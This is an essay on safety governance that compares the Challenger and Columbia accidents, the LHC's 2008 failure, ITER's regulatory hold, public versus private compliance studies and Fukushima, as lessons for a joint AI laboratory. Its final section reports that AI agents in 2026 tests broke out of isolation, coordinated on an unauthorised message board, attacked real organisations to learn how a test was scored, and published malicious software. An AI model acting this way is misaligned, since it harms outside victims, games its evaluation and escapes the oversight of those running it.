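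A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might make it slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials treated the need for safety as evidence of safety, replying that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people.

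Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. When Feynman collected estimates of the failure risk for the Shuttle's main engines alone, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, compared with about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

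Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated to keep government funding, or they may have believed the figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

Feynman also found a group inside NASA that did much better. The people who checked the Shuttle's flight software worked separately from those who wrote it and tested it as a suspicious customer would. They treated any error they found as serious and traced its origin, and they had found only about six in all the program's changes. But managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests as an unnecessary expense. NASA owned both the software and the boosters, so public ownership can't explain why it checked the software so much better.

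### Normalisation of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain how NASA came to accept damaged seals. In her account, when something departs from the design, engineers study it, find what looks like a margin of safety, and fly again. When nothing goes wrong, they come to expect the problem and judge the next, perhaps larger, departure against the new normal instead of the original design.

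In 1984 Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a booster's O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Marshall therefore recorded that erosion was no reason to delay future launches. Feynman objected that NASA's formula for predicting erosion was off by a factor of two for some of the data it was based on, and that a ring designed not to erode has no safety margin once it does.

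In July 1985, after a secondary O-ring had eroded in another joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. Because his project no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, it left the erosion out of the reports that would have alerted Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the Challenger launch, had what he called a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary weather.

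In deliberate risk-taking, managers know that the danger is serious and accept it to keep to the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced people that flying was safe. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette to show that surviving one shot tells you little about the next. He and Vaughan can both be right, since people can sincerely believe a bad argument.

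If Vaughan is right, NASA had less need for someone with the authority to stop launches than for outside reviewers who still compared the evidence with the original design.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years of O-ring erosion better than the night before Challenger's launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had told NASA's managers directly that the cold was beyond anything they had tested. Treating the 1983 waiver as innocent habit also seems too generous if NASA issued it to allow a launch a few days later.

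### What NASA had changed by 2003

Columbia's last flight tested whether NASA had kept the lesson of Challenger. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing. Sixteen days later, as the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, fired foam at a similar wing panel to see whether it could do such damage, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

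The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern that had preceded the Challenger accident. The design rules didn't allow the external tank to shed foam that might hit the orbiter, but it had shed foam on more than four-fifths of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat the dents as repairs to make between missions. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, and managers didn't follow up. The board noted that engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe.

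NASA had made real changes after 1986. It redesigned the booster joints, and they did not fail in the next 110 flights. It took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes several other steps the agency took in the first year to reduce the number of launches it needed. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had asked.

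The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the Shuttle program, and that safety staff were still funded by the projects they were supposed to check. Budgets and staff had shrunk through the 1990s. Managers were also working to a new deadline, 19 February 2004, for a major stage of the International Space Station. The board concluded that NASA had never properly fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident, and it blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam strike.

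NASA kept the hardware changes it made after the Challenger accident, but it found safety habits harder to maintain, partly because successful flights made them seem good enough. It flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew. If the risk of losing a crew had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long would have been about 42%, so the run was weak evidence that the Shuttle had become safe.

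NASA did better after the Columbia accident. When the Shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, the external tank shed a large piece of foam again. It missed the orbiter, but NASA grounded the fleet for almost another year.

### What an open society added

The openness of American society made the most difference after the accidents. The Rogers Commission took its oath on 6 February 1986, nine days after Challenger broke up, and reported four months later. At a televised hearing, Feynman dipped O-ring rubber in iced water to show that cold made it less resilient. He came close to dissenting from the final report, but the commission published his criticisms with it. Within weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that Thiokol's executives had drafted the launch recommendation without their engineers' support. By contrast, the IAEA's advisers didn't correct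 their account of Chernobyl until 1992.

Openness also gave some protection to people who had objected. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, after he testified that he had argued against launching. Members of Congress protested, and the company later put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

NASA also grounded the shuttle fleet after the Challenger accident. The National Academies' assessment of NASA's launch rate used an 18-month delay as its baseline. NASA then announced a 24-month delay, but didn't fly the shuttle again for 32 months. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's first reactor about five months after the explosion. Political systems don't entirely explain the difference, since a country can do without a spacecraft more easily than without electricity.

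Press freedom and congressional oversight did not protect Challenger's crew. NASA's waivers were in its own files, and reporters and members of Congress could ask about them, but few outsiders seem to have known there was anything to ask about until the Shuttle broke up.

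## Accidents, regulators and delays at CERN and ITER

States created CERN and ITER by treaty and gave them legal immunities, which makes them the most similar existing institutions to a jointly owned AI laboratory. They differ in how much power outsiders have to stop them. ITER's managers, unlike NASA's, must submit their safety case to an outside regulator, the French one, before they may assemble their reactor. CERN's managers show their safety documents to French and Swiss officials under a looser arrangement.

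### Who could stop CERN

CERN's highest authority is its Council, in which each member state has one vote. The Council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory, usually for one five-year term, though Fabiola Gianotti served two. According to Engelen and 't Hart's *CERN* (2021), under the founding convention of 1953 CERN may not do military work and must make its results public, and its staff must not follow the wishes of any one member state. Their account is admiring, and Engelen was CERN's chief scientific officer until 2008.

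According to Forkel-Wirth (2016), a radiation-protection specialist at CERN, the laboratory's immunities are meant to prevent any single member state from influencing it directly. But they also mean French and Swiss inspectors can't simply enforce their own law there, so their oversight depends on what CERN has agreed to.

For years CERN had separate agreements with France and Switzerland. The LHC lies under their border, so different safety rules covered the French and Swiss parts of what is technically one machine, according to CERN's *Tripartite agreement*. The three parties signed a joint agreement in November 2010, which took effect in September 2011. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, welcomed it in *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN.

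French and Swiss authorities have limited control over safety at CERN. According to the official French text of the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011), CERN has the primary responsibility for safety and writes its own rules. The authorities confirm in writing that these rules protect people as well as national law would, and in doing so they must take account of CERN's operating needs. They meet CERN at least twice a year and visit its sites on dates and themes that all three parties agree in advance, with extra visits if circumstances require. After a visit they can make requests, and CERN must reply, though the agreement doesn't oblige it to comply.

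France and Switzerland keep the right to act in the interest of their own security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operation. A dispute over the agreement would go to the president of CERN's Council and, if that failed, to an arbitrator. The host countries also have practical leverage, since they authorise CERN's imports and exports of radioactive material and dispose of its radioactive waste. But neither regulator can shut down a machine itself, so if CERN's managers and Council were determined to run one that the inspectors objected to, stopping them would be a diplomatic matter.

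### Why France can stop ITER

The founding agreement among ITER's seven members requires ITER to observe the laws of France, its host country, on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and the environment (Article 14). ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty (Article 12). The agreement's text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

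ITER's *Rules and regulations* attributes the exception to the nuclear nature of the work. The reactor will burn tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and neutrons from the fusion reaction will make the machine itself radioactive. ITER agreed to go through French licensing as a "basic nuclear installation", the legal category that also covers France's power reactors (Poole 2011, *Safety at ITER*). CERN does not belong to that category (Roy 2007, *Licensing procedure for LHC*).

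The members also limited their own power to override French rules. ITER's Council decides most questions by consensus or, failing that, by votes weighted by contribution. But any decision on Article 14 needs the consent of Euratom, the European nuclear body that is formally ITER's host, so the other six members can't outvote Europe on safety. The director-general is responsible for safety and must refuse instructions from governments, but is still bound by French safety law.

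The agreement's main articles set no penalty for breaking that law. France's power over ITER comes from the licence, because the regulator can refuse permission for the next step.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | CERN writes them; France and Switzerland confirm that they are equivalent to national law | French law |
| Stopping power outside the project | Host countries may ask CERN to suspend operation | French regulator may withhold permission to proceed |
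| Votes | One per member state | Weighted by contribution; unanimity on the largest questions |
| Members' contributions | Mainly cash | Largely components that members have made at home |

ITER also has an internal check that CERN's host agreement doesn't provide. Every two years, the Council appoints an independent assessor, with full access to staff and records, to evaluate how effectively ITER is managed. The Council sets the scope of the assessment, and the assessor would report any safety problem only to the Council, which represents the project's owners.

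### A bad joint in the tunnel

Faulty soldering caused the LHC's breakdown in 2008. The accident had no connection with black holes or strangelets, which CERN had dismissed as dangers that summer.

The LHC steers its beams around a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. Liquid helium keeps the magnets at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, where their cables carry current without resistance. About 10,000 joints connect the cables. Each joint also has a copper part that briefly carries the current if the cable warms up and stops superconducting, an event engineers call a quench.

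CERN sent the first beam around the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. It hadn't finished testing every section of the ring at high current, but the first beams needed very little current. On 19 September, engineers were raising the current in one of the ring's eight sectors when a joint between two magnets failed at about 9,000 amperes.

Myers (2009), then CERN's director of accelerators, reconstructed the failure in *CERN MAC Introduction*, a briefing for a new committee of outside specialists. The joint contained too little solder, which gave it a resistance of about 200 billionths of an ohm. The current through it therefore produced about 15 watts of heat, in a spot where the cable also had poor contact with the copper. As the cable warmed, it stopped superconducting, its resistance rose and it produced still more heat. Less than a second after the resistance appeared, CERN recorded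 1 volt across the faulty section, which corresponds to a power of about 9,000 watts at a current of 9,000 amperes. The joint melted, and the current jumped the gap as an electric arc.

No instrument on these connections was sensitive enough to detect the early warming. CERN's existing systems worked as designed, cutting off the power and starting to drain the stored energy. But the arc had already punctured the helium vessel, and helium rushed into the vacuum that insulates the magnets.

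The relief valves there could handle only about 2 kilograms of helium a second because the designers had assumed a smaller worst case, but the leak released about 20. Pressure built up against the barriers that divide the vacuum into compartments and broke magnets loose from their anchors in the concrete floor. Soot from the electrical arc and shreds of insulation spread along the beam pipes.

### What CERN told the public

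Four weeks after the accident, CERN (2008) published a summary and a technical report. It identified the faulty connection, described the broken anchors and acknowledged that it hadn't established why the joint's resistance had grown. It estimated that at most 29 magnets would need repair, though others might have to be removed for cleaning.

CERN's December update, *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), raised the numbers, reporting that engineers were removing 53 magnets and planned to rebuild 39 of them with new cores. It also stated that the precise origin of the fault "will always remain speculative", because the accident had destroyed the joint. Technicians had produced similar defects in the laboratory, but only by departing far from the proper procedure. The update was candid by the standards of the cases so far, and it appeared less than three months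 after the accident. The Soviet government never published anything comparable about the 1975 accident at Leningrad.

There is more reason to doubt CERN's statement in the October summary that proper safety procedures were in force and that nobody had been at risk. Nobody was hurt, but a large helium leak can push the breathable air out of a tunnel, and Myers included both this hazard and the blast in his fault tree. CERN's director-general set up a task force on the safety of people underground, and five outside experts reviewed its assessment in *Report of the External Advisory Committee* (Hoppe, Manzlak and colleagues, 2009).

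CERN then tightened its rules. During high-current tests it would close the tunnel and the affected service areas and send patrols to check that they were empty. Some of these changes were slow to become permanent. *Safety Taskforce follow-up in perspective with 2nd LHC physics run in 2011* (Trant, 2010) reported in January 2010, after the machine had restarted, that many of the new measures were temporary and valid only for the first run.

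### Restarting at half energy

CERN's engineers took new measurements and found two suspicious joints inside magnets that had already passed their tests at full strength. In the spring of 2009, stricter inspection during the repairs uncovered a different kind of fault, gaps that soldering could leave in the copper around the cables. A joint with such a gap works normally until a quench, when the current has no safe path and the cable may melt.

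The copper therefore limited the safe current, and so the safe beam energy. In February, CERN had planned to run at 5 TeV per beam, below the design energy of 7 TeV. By August it had to choose between repairing all the doubtful copper joints, which would have delayed physics until 2010, and running at whatever energy was safe without further repairs. It chose to run without the repairs. According to CERN's *The latest from the LHC* (2009), analysis of resistance measurements from the whole ring showed that 3.5 TeV was a safe starting energy.

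Beams circulated again in November 2009, 14 months after the accident. In *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009), CERN had promised a later rise towards 5 TeV, but it stayed at 3.5 TeV through 2011 and went only to 4 TeV in 2012. It discovered the Higgs boson, the particle it most wanted to find, before shutting the machine down for about two years to rework the joints.

But CERN's managers were willing to take some risk to save time. A meeting in early 2009 considered two ways of fitting larger relief valves. Fitting them all round the ring before the restart would reduce the damage if another joint failed, while fitting half and leaving the rest for the following year would let physics start sooner. Management chose to fit half. It also decided to run through the winter, when electricity costs more, which gained 20 weeks of physics. Myers wrote that the repair schedule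 had no contingency.

He treats the worst imaginable accident rather casually in his slides. Nobody had calculated its probability, but most specialists thought it was "approaching zero". CERN's designers had already underestimated the worst case once. The decision is defensible because the managers didn't rely on that opinion alone. They agreed unanimously that there would be no collisions until a new system for detecting bad joints was fully working, and they kept people out of the tunnel when a large leak was possible. A second accident would mainly have meant expense and delay for CERN.

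The French and Swiss authorities don't appear to have forced any of these choices. Outsiders reviewed the LHC's risks and its protection system, and the committee Myers was briefing had eight members from laboratories in Italy, Germany, Japan, China and the United States. These outsiders could only advise CERN, which had sole power to decide.

### Parts that didn't fit

ITER has not had an accident like CERN's, mainly because it has not yet started operating. Its problems have come during assembly. The vacuum vessel, the hollow steel ring that will contain the fusion reaction, is made of nine sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe. Each member supplies its parts through its own domestic agency. The director-general has to ensure that the components are sound, but he doesn't run the agencies that order them.

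A management assessment raised this problem in 2013. The assessment team, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that decision-making was slow and confused. It recommended aligning the interests of the central organisation and the domestic agencies, setting a realistic schedule, cutting the number of senior managers and speeding up the change of director-general. It also recommended instilling a nuclear safety culture, seven years after the members had agreed to follow French nuclear law. The Council kept the report confidential, but *The New Yorker* obtained a summary and published it in early 2014. A new director-general, Bernard Bigot, took over in 2015.

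ITER's managers intended to start welding the vessel together in 2022. The French regulator, ASN, had made this a hold point, a stage that the project couldn't pass without its permission, because engineers can't easily undo such welds. In January 2022 it refused permission, for three technical reasons:

- Some of the sectors had arrived with edges out of shape, and ITER hadn't shown that it could weld the mismatched surfaces soundly.
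- ITER hadn't shown that its shielding would adequately limit workers' exposure to radiation.
- Extra shielding would add weight, and ITER hadn't yet proved that the building's foundation slab could bear it.

The last two reasons are connected, since the obvious remedy for too little shielding makes the load on the slab worse.

In May 2022, with the hold still in place, ITER lowered the first sector into the assembly pit. This was allowed because it involved no welding, but ITER seems to have been trying to keep to its timetable. That November it announced a second defect, in the thermal shields that protect the very cold magnets from heat. The shields have about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe welded to their panels, and traces of chlorine trapped beside the welds had corroded the steel, leaving cracks about 2 millimetres deep in places. In 2023 ITER lifted the sector out again for repair.

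It's hard to say how much of this outcome to credit to the regulator. ITER already knew that the sectors were out of shape. Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot after his death in May 2022, might have ordered the repairs anyway, particularly once the cracked pipes made disassembly necessary. But the regulator refused permission to weld before anyone had announced the pipe defect, while ITER's managers still wanted to go ahead. If it had agreed, they might have had to cut the vessel open to reach the pipes.

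### A new schedule

When ITER's members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in about 2016. By 2016 they expected it in 2025. In 2024 ITER presented a new schedule, in which research begins in 2034. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that would yield large amounts of energy, follows in 2039, four years later than previously planned. ITER estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

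Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, an essay on ITER, attributes much of the project's earlier trouble to thin margins. The designers had packed the components so tightly that there was no room for a part that came out slightly wrong, and a change to one part forced changes to many others. According to the essay, an overambitious schedule also makes people hesitate to report problems and tolerate defective parts in the hope of avoiding a delay. Once a project is very late, some conclude that it can't recover and stop caring how late it is.

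That last effect is nearly the opposite of the embarrassment that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If the essay is right, repeated delays at ITER made postponement normal. This may be safer than pressing ahead, but it isn't evidence of a good safety culture, since people resigned to delays may not report defects either.

The essay claims a recovery at ITER. Before 2023 ITER completed only about 60% of its scheduled work, measured by value, and since then it has completed slightly more than scheduled. Part of that improvement must come from an easier schedule. Stronger evidence is that the value of work done in 2025 was more than double that of any year before 2023. ITER also lowered a different sector into the pit in April 2025, and later that year it put back the one it had lifted out.

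ITER's injury record has been fairly steady. *A holistic vision for safety* (2025) gives a rate of 4.5 for injuries that cause lost working time, which is usually measured per million hours worked. This equals about 7.4 injured workers a year per thousand employed, which ITER calls good for the construction industry. ITER had recorded 20 such injuries by mid-September 2025, compared with 18 at the same point in 2024 and more in earlier years.

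Nobody at ITER had been seriously injured in 2025, but there was a close call in May, when a 750-tonne crane struck a maintenance crane and knocked a piece of equipment more than 40 metres to the floor. ITER has since replaced its 12 site safety rules with nine simpler ones, and workers who break them three times can be excluded from the site. All these figures concern building work, so they can't show how well ITER will handle tritium, which it doesn't yet use.

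### What shared ownership contributed

Robinson (2019) interviewed more than 70 people connected with CERN, ITER and the International Space Station for *Science Mega-Project Communities*, and judged all three remarkably effective at getting countries to work together. At the time, ITER was completing little more than half of its scheduled work. Both can be true because Robinson was asking how states avoid deadlock, and states can cooperate for decades on a project that is going badly.

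Shared ownership probably caused some of ITER's defects and slowed the response to them. Members wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided the work by country. As a result, more parts from different suppliers had to fit together. The ITER agreement also requires members to agree unanimously to appoint a director-general, change the main management structure or revise the total budget, so a single member can hold up a reform.

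But CERN's bad joints are a reason not to blame the treaty for everything. CERN collects mostly cash and manages construction centrally, yet it still had poor soldering in many places around the ring, both in joints that contractors made inside the magnets and in joints that workers made in the tunnel. A company or a single government could have made the same mistake. It's also unclear whether one country would have built ITER's vessel better, since nobody had ever made one that size.

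Having several member states as owners didn't provide much scrutiny either. There is little sign that any of them spotted the weak joints at CERN or insisted on halting assembly at ITER. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, halted assembly at ITER under French law. Soviet reactor designers had belonged to the same state as their regulator, but ASN did not answer to ITER's Council. It still had a connection to the project, because France belongs to Euratom and had fought hard to host ITER, so its independence from the French government mattered as much as its independence from ITER.

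### Neither body was in a real race

According to Engelen and 't Hart, CERN's leaders in its early years regularly told the Council that the Americans would win the race in physics. They called decisions urgent and sometimes presented governments with decisions already made. The civil servants on the Council found such claims hard to challenge. CERN also had a rival in 2009, when physicists at the Tevatron collider near Chicago were searching for the Higgs boson too, but it still started the Large Hadron Collider at half its design energy.

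If Americans had found the Higgs first, CERN would have lost a discovery and some prestige, but no member state would have been poorer or less safe. CERN had no product to sell or weapon to deliver. ITER's members are all entitled to its results, so none gains by finishing before the others. Private companies now promise fusion power sooner than ITER will produce it, but ITER is an experiment and was not meant to sell electricity.

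France could therefore delay ITER and lose little beyond its share of the bill. No regulator has refused CERN or ITER permission while the host government believed a rival state was about to reach the same goal first.

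## Whether state-owned operators are less safe than private ones

The reactors, spacecraft and accelerators in these cases all belonged to governments, so their records can't show whether private owners would have been more careful. In some industries, public and private operators do the same work under the same rules, and a few researchers have compared them. These comparisons matter because the present alternative to an international AI project is a handful of companies.

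### Clean air and clean water

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that a public operator might break safety rules more often than a private one, partly because compliance is harder to pay for. A company that must buy pollution equipment can usually pass the cost on to its customers if its competitors have to buy it too, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to fund it.

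The other reason is that penalties work badly on public bodies. When a regulator fines a city's water department, the money comes from the residents the regulator is meant to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not realistically shut down the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

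Konisky and Teodoro tested the idea on EPA records. For the Clean Air Act, they used 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. They compared facilities within the same state and year, and adjusted for the type of facility, its past violations, and the wealth and racial make-up of the county.

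| Outcome | Average | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules at some point in a year | 11% of facilities | 1 percentage point higher (9% of the average) |
| Serious breach of air rules in a year | 5% of facilities | 1 percentage point higher (20% of the average) |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 more (14% of the average) |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 more (29% of the average) |
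| Fine after breaking air rules | | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | | About 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

The percentages for water probably understate the gap, because Konisky and Teodoro divide the extra violations by the average for all utilities, not just private ones. The coefficients in their model imply that a public utility commits about 1.6 times as many health violations as an otherwise similar private one, and about 1.7 times as many monitoring violations. Monitoring violations, which are missed samples or late reports, are better evidence about management than health violations, because a utility that draws on a dirty river will have trouble with its water whoever owns it.

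Other results are weaker. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every large polluter, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public operators may also get the harder jobs, because a city can't stop serving a poor district with old pipes. In 2008 the economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec studied drinking-water violations and concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's own figures show several differences by ownership, and that the two studies broadly agree once the methods are matched. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

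A facility's past violations mattered far more than its owner. Breaking the air rules one year raised the chance of breaking them the next by 52 percentage points, while public ownership raised it by one. Part of this gap arises because an unfixed violation counts again the following year. But the result fits the view of Hadshar and the spacecraft engineer that how people run a project matters more than who owns it.

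Konisky and Teodoro's argument that companies can pass on the cost of safety looks weaker for AI, because companies can do this only if the rules bind their competitors, and no rule binds every frontier developer in the world. Their argument about penalties looks stronger, because governments that had spent hundreds of billions on a joint laboratory would be reluctant to punish it. France's regulator did hold up ITER, but France had little to lose from the delay.

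Even if the difference carried over in full, it might be small beside other uncertainties. Suppose a private laboratory wrongly approves one fatal proposal in a thousand, and a public one errs 20% more often. With ten fatal proposals, the chance of approving at least one would be about 1% for the private laboratory and 1.2% for the public one. With a thousand, the chances would be about 63% and 70%. In this example, the number of fatal proposals affects the risk much more than ownership does. A missed water sample is also a poor guide to how an operator would handle a danger that has never occurred.

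### Reactors that changed owners

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to an AI lab, because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of American commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. She looked at unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors, although her estimates were imprecise because such events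 are rare. Output at these reactors also rose by about 10 percentage points, which one might have expected to create more chances for something to go wrong.

Hausman suggests that the profit motive explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so on the open market every day offline costs its owner a lot of money. Accidents and malfunctions cause shutdowns, so an owner in that market has good reason to prevent them. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices stood to lose less from a shutdown.

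Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller events. She also cautions that the law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, which leaves the owner with too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could profit by keeping a dangerous reactor running, especially if the plant was due to close soon anyway.

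The safety gain may also be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in method and data. The effect became much smaller and less significant, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero without the data from 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. The finding of extra output has held up better, since *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) reproduced it with more years of data. A cautious reading is that the sales didn't measurably harm safety and may have helped it a little.

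This evidence does not compare state owners with private ones, because investors already owned most of the utilities that sold their reactors. The change was in how much money an owner lost when a reactor stopped. This is relevant to a joint AI laboratory only because some argue that people are more careful when they are free from commercial pressure. Here, under a strong regulator, more commercial pressure was accompanied by equal or better safety.

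Evidence from other countries is thin. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) studied reactors around the world and found that opening electricity markets had widely varying effects on reliability, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability here means how dependably a reactor produces power, so the results bear on safety only indirectly. American reactors also outperformed those in other rich countries that had opened their markets earlier and further, which suggests that something besides the market affected performance.

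### Fukushima

The best-known disaster at a privately owned nuclear plant began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), whose shares traded on the stock exchange.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in *The Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, didn't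 order protection against such a tsunami.

The commission also described how, in the 1990s, a government safety body told the operators that they didn't need to prepare for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. Chernobyl's designers had to keep their regulator uninformed, whereas in Japan the regulator and the company knew much the same things and agreed not to act on them.

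TEPCO's motive was close to the one that Hausman thinks made American owners safer. According to the commission, the company opposed new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. An owner who wants to avoid shutdowns can maintain the plant well or persuade the regulator not to require them, and which is cheaper depends on the regulator. Most of the cost of TEPCO's choice fell on other people, and in 2012 the Japanese government took majority control of the company to keep it from collapsing.

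Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience, but the Onagawa plant is evidence against that explanation. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, but Tohoku Electric had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Tohoku Electric and Tepco were both private companies with the same regulator and national culture.

Counting the worst accidents doesn't help much either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* covers three reactor accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Private companies owned two of the three plants. Suppose, for illustration, that state and private operators had each run half of the world's reactors, and that state operators were three times as likely to have such an accident. Private operators would still have about a 16% chance of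 having at least two of the first three. Three accidents are too few to rule out a difference of that size in either direction.

### Bostrom's doubt about the literature

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers private ownership of AI development. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, he proposes that companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, while the host government regulates them. He thinks a "CERN for AGI" would need huge public funding, might struggle to keep up with companies, and would find it hard to keep secrets with an international staff. He grants that such a project might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers.

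A reader of Bostrom's proposal objected that the profit motive can corrupt the people inside a company, and Bostrom answered that officials misuse their powers too. Another reader asked whether research on corruption could compare the public and private sectors. Bostrom suspected that it would be "difficult to get much useful signal on this from the academic literature". He thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run a corporate or a government project.

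His remark was about the misuse of power, not accidents, so he wasn't dismissing Konisky and Teodoro or Hausman, but it applies fairly well to their findings. Konisky and Teodoro found that public utilities miss more water samples than private ones, and Hausman found that selling reactors to profit-seeking owners did no visible harm. Neither result is much evidence about a laboratory that could do irreversible damage.

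In the same discussion, Bostrom argued that a regulated company has two veto points, because both the company and the host government can refuse to go ahead, while a government laboratory has only one. The second veto is an advantage if the company and the government would refuse for different reasons. At Fukushima, both the operator and the government had a veto, and neither used it. Bostrom's plan would also let the host government own shares, so the regulator's employer would have a stake in the company's success.

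### Private AI developers in 2026

If trust in particular people is what matters, the record of today's AI companies is relevant because they are the alternative to a joint laboratory and because MacAskill would hire one or more of them to run it.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers thought they had isolated the agents from one another. In August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This kind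 of misalignment was familiar, but OpenAI hadn't prepared for it on this scale.

Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the breaches dated back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

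The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Brundage and MacAskill's prediction that a company with rivals close behind will not commit to waiting for them.

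But both companies did stop some of their work that summer:

- Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026).
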